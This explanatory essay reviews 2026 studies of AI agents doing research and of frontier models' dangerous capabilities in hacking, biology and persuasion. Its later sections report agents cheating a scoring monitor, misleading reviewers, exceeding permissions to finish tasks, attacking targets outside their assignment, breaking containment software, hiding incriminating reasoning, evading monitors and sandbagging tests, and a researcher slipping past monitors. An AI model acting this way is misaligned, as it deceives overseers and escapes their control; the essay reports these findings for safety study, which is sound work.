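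The team behind the study spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two team members. The agents dropped their best ideas too soon. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of trying a new approach, it decided to write a paper arguing that what it had been trying to build couldn't exist.

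The researchers had expected some of this from trial runs, and had told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours. But they also let a second copy of the model waive the rule if it judged that an agent had explored enough.

Feedback didn't help much either. The agents' own referee never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults the human reviewers later found. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less. Africa noticed that the first agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A good researcher might have started again, and the agents had the tools to do so.

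The agents also had money left. The personality agent used just over a third of its budget for the model, and the alarm agent used about 40%. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee rejected the paper again. The agents seemed to judge poorly how much they could do in the time left. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

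To check that OpenClaw wasn't to blame, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which the data had changed, which the first agent had used very little. But its experiments were still too small, and the project again ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

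### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The alarm question might be unusually hard, and a negative result might be correct for some of the approaches the agent tried. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent tested don't work in his experience either, but he objected to how much it concluded from them.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Africa wrote in his review that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. That is a fair complaint from an expert, but a blind reviewer couldn't have held it against the agent. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. They disclosed this and published the reviews, and the faults the reviewers describe are specific enough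 for other experts to check.

A more basic limit is that no person tried to answer either question in six days with the same budget. The original authors took months and used far more computing power, and plenty of good researchers would fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in a week. The researchers reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers mainly objected to poor choices, which more time wouldn't have fixed. I think this is right about these two papers, but we still don't know how often a person would make the same choices under the same deadline.

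The study also doesn't show how the strongest models would do. The researchers couldn't properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse without extended reasoning, especially at writing and reading the literature, so at least some of these weaknesses depend on how a model is run.

### Ten alignment failures and a score to improve

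The same model did much better at alignment research when it had a score to improve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in the material a model is reading
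- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion weights) that showed it clearly. Four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five copies of Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents could build on each other's code, and each began its next attempt in a fresh session with notes on what it had already tried.

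The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for each failure. For benchmark b, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

Here the baseline is the small model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average would be 35% and its geometric mean about 23%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall, so an agent couldn't score well by improving results on only the easiest one.

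The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure secret from them. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of a set of longer conversations in which another AI invented new situations to provoke it.

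A training method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but this check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points in following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

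### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. All had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers carried out each idea and scored it in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

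Anthropic's researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't try an idea, see its score and improve it. The agents could do this repeatedly, and their result for each failure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be nearly 8 points too high on average. The people's best idea was chosen from only about four per failure, so its score gained much less from luck. The agents' success on the hidden benchmarks shows that their improvement was real, but not how large their lead over people would be in a fair contest.

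The best human and agent ideas for deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it would give to a plain question. The agents may have won on deception by testing and adjusting a familiar idea rather than having a better one.

In another experiment, 30 runs that started from the human ideas had about the same results as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that for well-studied problems, an expert's suggestion adds little to what the agents can find for themselves. The agents may still have needed human ideas, since all of them had read the published literature.

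Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to what developers would need, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was trying to raise scores on the same kind of automated test that produced the final score, so the result may partly reflect fitting the test.

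### Why the two results fit together

Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain why the results differed. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's agents could find out quickly whether an idea worked. Testing a bad idea took half an hour of training, and a low score was reason enough to try something else. The agents working on the unpublished questions had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was bad or that the experiment was too small.

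Anthropic's agents had some of the same habits, but these did less harm. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic approach from the literature, and on power seeking 95% did. The agents that explored more widely didn't get better scores. Exploring narrowly worked because earlier researchers had already found approaches that could succeed, so the agents only had to find a good version of one. The same habit would be a serious weakness on a question where the known approaches fail.

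People had also made many of the hard judgments in advance. They chose the ten failures, read examples from every benchmark before including it, and decided which test to hide. These choices mattered because when the agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the results didn't carry over to other tests.

Older research also suggests that an outside check can greatly improve results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. One test required planning a trip that met many requirements at once, such as a budget and a set of dates. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models did so about 10% of the time. When researchers added programs that checked the plans, the best system reached about 65%.

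The two 2026 studies differ in other ways too, so they don't prove that the automatic check explains all of the difference in their results. Anthropic built its system for this job and restarted the agents regularly, which may have stopped them from forgetting their instructions. Its agents made many attempts at each problem, while the other study's agents had to produce one paper. Anthropic's agents also had an easier goal, improving a small model's behaviour rather than writing an original paper for a leading conference. A better test would give the same agents the same question with and without a reliable score.

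### Which parts of alignment research have a check

Work on known failures is the clearest case where agents can already help. If people agree on how to measure sycophancy or resistance to jailbreaks, agents can test hundreds of ways to improve a model's score. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic's researchers paid people. Both studies show that agents can also do the engineering for less well-defined projects, as long as a person decides which experiments to run and what the results mean.

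Other parts have no such check. Chen and colleagues mention scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal as examples. Finding a new kind of failure is also hard to score, because nobody can build a benchmark for a problem they haven't noticed. Deciding whether a good benchmark result means that a model will behave well in real use is hard to score too.

Automatic measurement covers only part of some topics. Deception is one of Anthropic's ten failures, and the benchmark for it measures whether a small model will contradict something it knows when a user pressures it. Agents can reduce this behavior. But a scheming model might recognize the test and behave well until it had a better opportunity, and a benchmark score wouldn't reveal this. In personality research, a computer can measure how each change affects a model, but somebody still has to choose traits that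 matter and measures that aren't circular.

People can move some work from one side to the other by inventing new tests. This is probably one of the most useful things human safety researchers can do while agents have this mix of skills. It will get harder, though, if the most important failures appear only after an agent has worked for several days, because each test will then take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that this may make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

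### What these tests leave open about danger

None of these tests measures whether a model can break into networks, help to make weapons or escape its operators' control, so a low score on research is not evidence that a model is safe. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers could still manage rented computers, fix unexpected faults and work for days with very little help, which would all be useful to a hacker. They were weakest where they had no clear sign of success. Since a successful break-in is easy to recognize, hacking may be more like the work that agents are good at. This argument rests only on similarity and doesn't account for defenders trying to stop the attack.

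The logs contain some bad behaviour, but not enough to show what a more capable or more determined model would do. Anthropic's monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had only retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, though eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection. In the other study, the researchers found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers, although the main agent had to correct five false reports from its helpers.

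The agent that failed to build an alarm wrongly claimed that nobody could build one of that kind. A similar error in a safety study might lead a developer to abandon a good way of detecting deception. An expert who had spent months on the problem noticed the agent's mistake at once, but there may not yet be anyone with that expertise in some areas of alignment.

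## Tests of dangerous capability on the same generation of models

A model can be a poor independent researcher and still be good at things that could cause serious harm. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on an open research question in 2026, it used its whole budget and contributed nothing new. Yet in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. High is a danger threshold in OpenAI's framework, one level below "Critical". Sol stayed below High in AI self-improvement, the category closest to research ability. People hope for roughly the reverse, a model that is good at research but not dangerous.

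### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the test. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

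If the steps of an attack were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete the attack in three attempts out of ten. Research agents in 2025 succeeded at single parts of an experiment only 20–35% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the steps of an attack are smaller than the parts of an experiment, but they show that a long chain of tasks is no longer enough to prevent a model from succeeding.

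In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported AISI's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI designed Cooling Tower around the computers that run industrial equipment. The April version had failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so that failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

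Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's ability. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%, and a difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, while AISI's later figure was 3. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that the newer Mythos Preview had improved.

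AISI also has 95 shorter tasks that each test one or a few skills. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

AISI's figures support the claim that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Some people use this claim to argue that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses their argument. But the similarity is little reason to worry less, because it would mean that two companies have a model that can carry out a long attack.

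A better reason for caution is that AISI's networks were easy targets. They had no defenders, and AISI gave the models access at the start and didn't penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it's inside, but that the tests don't show whether it could attack a well-defended one.

These tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation that came closer to measuring what models do unasked. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher rate could mean that it is more skilled, more willing to go beyond its task, or both. AISI ran the simulation without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that block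 dangerous activity, so the rates don't describe the product most customers use.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, it believed that the model had them. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things:

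- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a web browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and the model could use up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

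This resembles open-ended research in some ways. Nobody knew in advance where the flaws were, and the agent had to choose what to look at and keep going after failures. Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave up on all its approaches to an open machine-learning question within 14 hours. The most likely reason is that a successful attack is easy to recognize. But these are different models, and Astra might also do better than Opus 4.8 on the research question.

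Irregular, a security company, separately tested Astra on 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On ten longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

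Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, since OpenAI defines Critical in terms of hardened systems and its experts saw Astra defeat two of them. But the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" systems can have very different amounts of protection. A Critical rating therefore doesn't mean that Astra can break into any system. Irregular still concluded that attackers could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk.

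Astra's cyber skills are themselves uneven. On Irregular's shorter challenges, it succeeded 100% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. Sol scored 51% on evasion, so this skill had hardly improved while the others had. If an attack required an agent to avoid detection on four separate occasions, with a 52% chance each time, it would succeed on all four about 7% of the time. This gives the hopeful argument some support, because most research doesn't require avoiding detection. But weak evasion only protects a network if somebody is monitoring it, and many networks are poorly defended.

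One of OpenAI's tests bears on containment more directly. The company built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses in its own systems, including programs that control what an agent can run and send out. Astra broke through 10 of them and Sol through 1. Developers therefore can't rely on this first layer of protection to contain a research agent. The result doesn't mean that Astra could escape, because OpenAI has further layers behind this software.

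### Biology

In biology, by contrast, CSIS reports that AI had no significant effect on whether novices completed a multistage laboratory task. The finding comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted the work, some with help from leading models of mid-2025. The trial is the strongest evidence that a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge without making a beginner much more capable in a laboratory.

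The trial can't show that AI had no effect, since a study of this size could miss a moderate one. The models are also well over a year old. And a trial with novices is little help in predicting what a trained biologist could do, because the biologist already has the hands-on skills the novices lacked.

AI helped more in another study that CSIS describes, which tested only written work. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would have been about 54%. These results suggest that AI had helped people write protocols far more than it had helped them carry them out.

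OpenAI's biology tests for Astra follow the same pattern. For one test, PhD scientists wrote 156 questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures that they had used and that weren't available online. Astra scored 48.4%, above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Models have therefore learned some of the practical knowledge that people once expected to stay in laboratories, at least well enough to answer short questions about it.

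Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level, where the concern is an expert working on a new kind of pathogen. In one, a model must predict how changes to a virus used in gene therapy affect its assembly. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and Sol 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

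Between July and September 2026, the number of Irregular's cyber challenges that OpenAI's best public model could solve more than doubled, while its score on the gene-therapy test didn't change. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also found mixed results. Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two tests of knowledge about viruses, did about as well as Sol on a third test and did worse on a fourth. Sol had already set records, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

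One SecureBio test measures both research ability and dangerous capability by having agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Reproducing a paper is ordinary research work that scientists would find useful, and the result looks dangerous only because of what the rebuilt models might help someone design.

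Anthropic made a similar distinction for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026. It found that the model had reached CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Both companies' findings are consistent with a model being useful to biologists but unable to help an expert create something new and catastrophic.

Physical work is a large part of the reason. In an example from CSIS, researchers used specialized AI models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, synthesized DNA and extensive laboratory screening. A rogue agent or a novice would lack all of these resources, which a well-equipped laboratory would have.

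### Persuasion

Current models are good at persuasion, a skill that a research model might be expected to lack because running experiments and writing code don't require it. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results measure how persuasive a model is once a person is already talking to it. CSIS points out that propaganda also needs an audience and a way to reach it, and an AI's ability to write well provides neither. But a research agent inside a company already has an audience in the people who read its reports and decide what to do next. If it is very persuasive but has poor judgment, its mistakes will be harder to catch.

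### Agents running without permission

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents could start operating on their own inside the companies that built them. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to private information about how staff used them. METR ran benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

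According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment, METR's term for a set of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

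The "motive" METR described was to complete tasks, not to gain power. When agents faced hard tasks, they often deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power. An agent could still start a small unauthorized deployment for the sake of a task, for example to get more computing power than it had been given.

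On software projects where progress was easy to check, the agents completed work that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Research doesn't usually need stealth, but it does need strategic judgment, which the agents also lacked when they abandoned good research ideas too early. If developers improve that judgment to get better researchers, they will also remove one of the obstacles that kept these agents from running a larger rogue deployment.

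METR was reassured partly because the most capable models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which let people monitor it. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have noticed the misbehavior almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher had.

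That conclusion applies to the models of early 2026. OpenAI found in September that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Without such instructions, it was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

### Thresholds reached "as a precaution"

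Developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold without showing that it has. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treats the model as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means that a rating can describe uncertainty about a model rather than the model's ability. For example, OpenAI's statements about Astra used the word "Critical" in both August and September, but the evidence had improved considerably in between. In August, OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" because early tests had worried the company. In September, it based its rating on working attacks that experts had examined.

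The distinction affects the weak version of the claim, that some current model is useful for research while staying below danger thresholds. GPT-5 isn't such a model if a precautionary rating counts as crossing a threshold, but it might be if only demonstrated ability counts. Precautionary ratings can therefore make the weak version look false when nobody knows whether it is.

They can't support it either. A developer that says it can't rule out a dangerous capability has not found that the model is safe, and a model that stays below a threshold may still have much of the ability being tested. For example, Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This was still below the company's indicative threshold for High in self-improvement.

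Ratings also lead to restrictions that can make a model less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, both reached Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened their default restrictions and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate research on software flaws. The new models are better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra but less helpful on permitted cyber tasks. Such restrictions limit what customers can do with a model without separating research ability from dangerous ability inside it, and they don't constrain staff or agents with access to an unrestricted version.

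### Research and danger side by side

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that threshold, though both models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

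The table puts these results beside the others. An empty cell means that none of the tests discussed so far covers that combination.

| Model | Research | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% on research-style science problems | | OpenAI: treated as High, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | AISI: 16 of 32 attack steps on average | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | AISI: finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts (newer version) | |
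| GPT-5.5 | | AISI: finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Two papers on open questions, both rejected; beat the best human idea on seven of seven alignment failures | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No new contribution on one open question; below High in self-improvement | OpenAI: treated as High; solved 34 of Irregular's 226 challenges | OpenAI: treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems; 78% of research bugs; below High in self-improvement | OpenAI: Critical; solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges | OpenAI: below the threshold on all four current Critical-level tests |
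| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | Reached CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | EconoTimes: below High in self-improvement | Infobae: Critical; 50.5% on recent browser flaws | EconoTimes: High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | EconoTimes: High in self-improvement; 9 points above GPT-6 Astra on scientific computer work | Infobae: Critical; 53.5% on recent browser flaws | EconoTimes: High |

Many cells are empty because different organisations tested different models for different purposes. Opus 4.8 has the most detailed research results but nothing in the danger columns, and the reverse is true of Mythos Preview. Anyone who combines Opus 4.8's rejected papers with Mythos Preview's attacks is comparing two different systems. The rows for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 Sol onwards are the most useful because each has at least one result in every column.

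In those rows, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both reached Critical in cybersecurity while still below High in self-improvement, so a model can be dangerous in cybersecurity without being strong at AI research. When attacking recently discovered flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 53.5% and well above GPT-6 Astra's 31.5%. Whatever separates the two GPT-6.2 models as AI researchers evidently matters much less for this kind of hacking.

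This counts against the middle version of the claim, in which models can automate safety research before they become seriously dangerous. At least in cybersecurity, models reached OpenAI's High threshold for danger before they reached its High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI chose each threshold separately, so High in one category isn't necessarily equivalent to High in another, and a lower bar for self-improvement could have changed the order. But the High threshold for self-improvement is presumably still well short of automating all safety research, which makes it harder to attribute the order to where OpenAI set the thresholds.

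Biology seems to offer more hope that research ability can be separated from danger. GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of useful research but does not reach the thresholds on OpenAI's most advanced biology tests. It is therefore useful to ask which dangerous capabilities a particular model has been prevented from gaining, or has not yet gained. The same model could be a reasonable choice for a biology laboratory worried about novel pathogens but a poor one for an AI company worried about its own network.

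### Why a low score can mislead

A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has shown that it can do it. But a model can fail and still have the ability if testers didn't give it enough time, suitable tools or good instructions. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

AISI's own tests show how much a token limit can affect results. To compare models over several years, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) for each of its shorter tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. When the limit was removed, it also solved the sixth every time. In the network simulations, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they ran out, so an attacker with more money could keep going past that point.

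Refusals can lower a score too. When OpenAI counted only the questions that Astra didn't refuse, its result on the laboratory test rose from 48.4% to 63.5%. For this reason, testers often use a version of the model trained not to refuse, or switch off the classifiers around it, as AISI did in a July 2026 exercise that OpenAI described. This doesn't always raise the score. On the test of protein mutations, the version of Astra that didn't refuse scored 0.35, slightly lower than the ordinary version's 0.40.

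A very low score may also reveal a problem with the test. In one biology test that OpenAI has since retired, a model saw five candidate proteins and had to find the one that binds to a target. Astra scored 0%, although picking one at random would be right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the models how many candidates were correct, so they may have been answering a different question. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software.

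Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks it may have remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling another. Recalling known flaws is still useful to an attacker, but it is a different skill from finding new ones. OpenAI therefore built the newer browser test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

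The hardest problem is a model that recognizes a test and does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized the tests and was less inclined to do well.

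He may be right, but the evidence is thin. The outside groups used different tests, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts also thought the model was weak at coming up with biological threats. OpenAI already considers some of its High-level tests nearly saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that testers can learn little from small changes. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much better than its predecessor on the browser test, so any sandbagging would have to be selective. Scores alone can't show whether the model was sandbagging, because a model that chooses not to do a task can give the same answers as one that can't do it.

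## Statistics across models and attempts to remove one skill without the other

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects are different. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a set and compared the rankings. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If research tests and danger tests follow the same pattern, a model that is good at research will usually be good at dangerous tasks too.

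Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks whose results span many years correlate strongly whatever they measure. A developer choosing a research model compares models released within months of each other, and the rankings of those models may agree much less.

### One scale for many benchmarks

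The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

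A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

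The formula has no separate term for research or for hacking. Two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark, so if one is better at research and the other at hacking, the difference appears only as prediction error. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the assumption of a single capability number "over-simplified".

The index is also a poor way to check whether research ability and danger rise together, because it includes tests of both. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists hacking tests, such as Cybench and ExploitBench, alongside PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can train other models. A model can raise its score by getting better at either hacking or training models.

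### The general factor and what it leaves out

The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

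Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a factor. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in scores. Every main benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model with a high value on this component tended to do well on all of them. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were about as large as those in random data. Much of the other half of the variation may therefore be noise rather than specialised skill. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models, which could make the first component look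 stronger than it is.

The borderline component separates two kinds of skill that matter here. Models with high values were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this "Claudiness", because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. This gives a little support to the hope that research ability can be separated from danger, since a model could be better at mathematics than its general ability suggests and worse at acting on a computer. But any protection from this gap was brief, because by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was very strong at both advanced mathematics and hacking.

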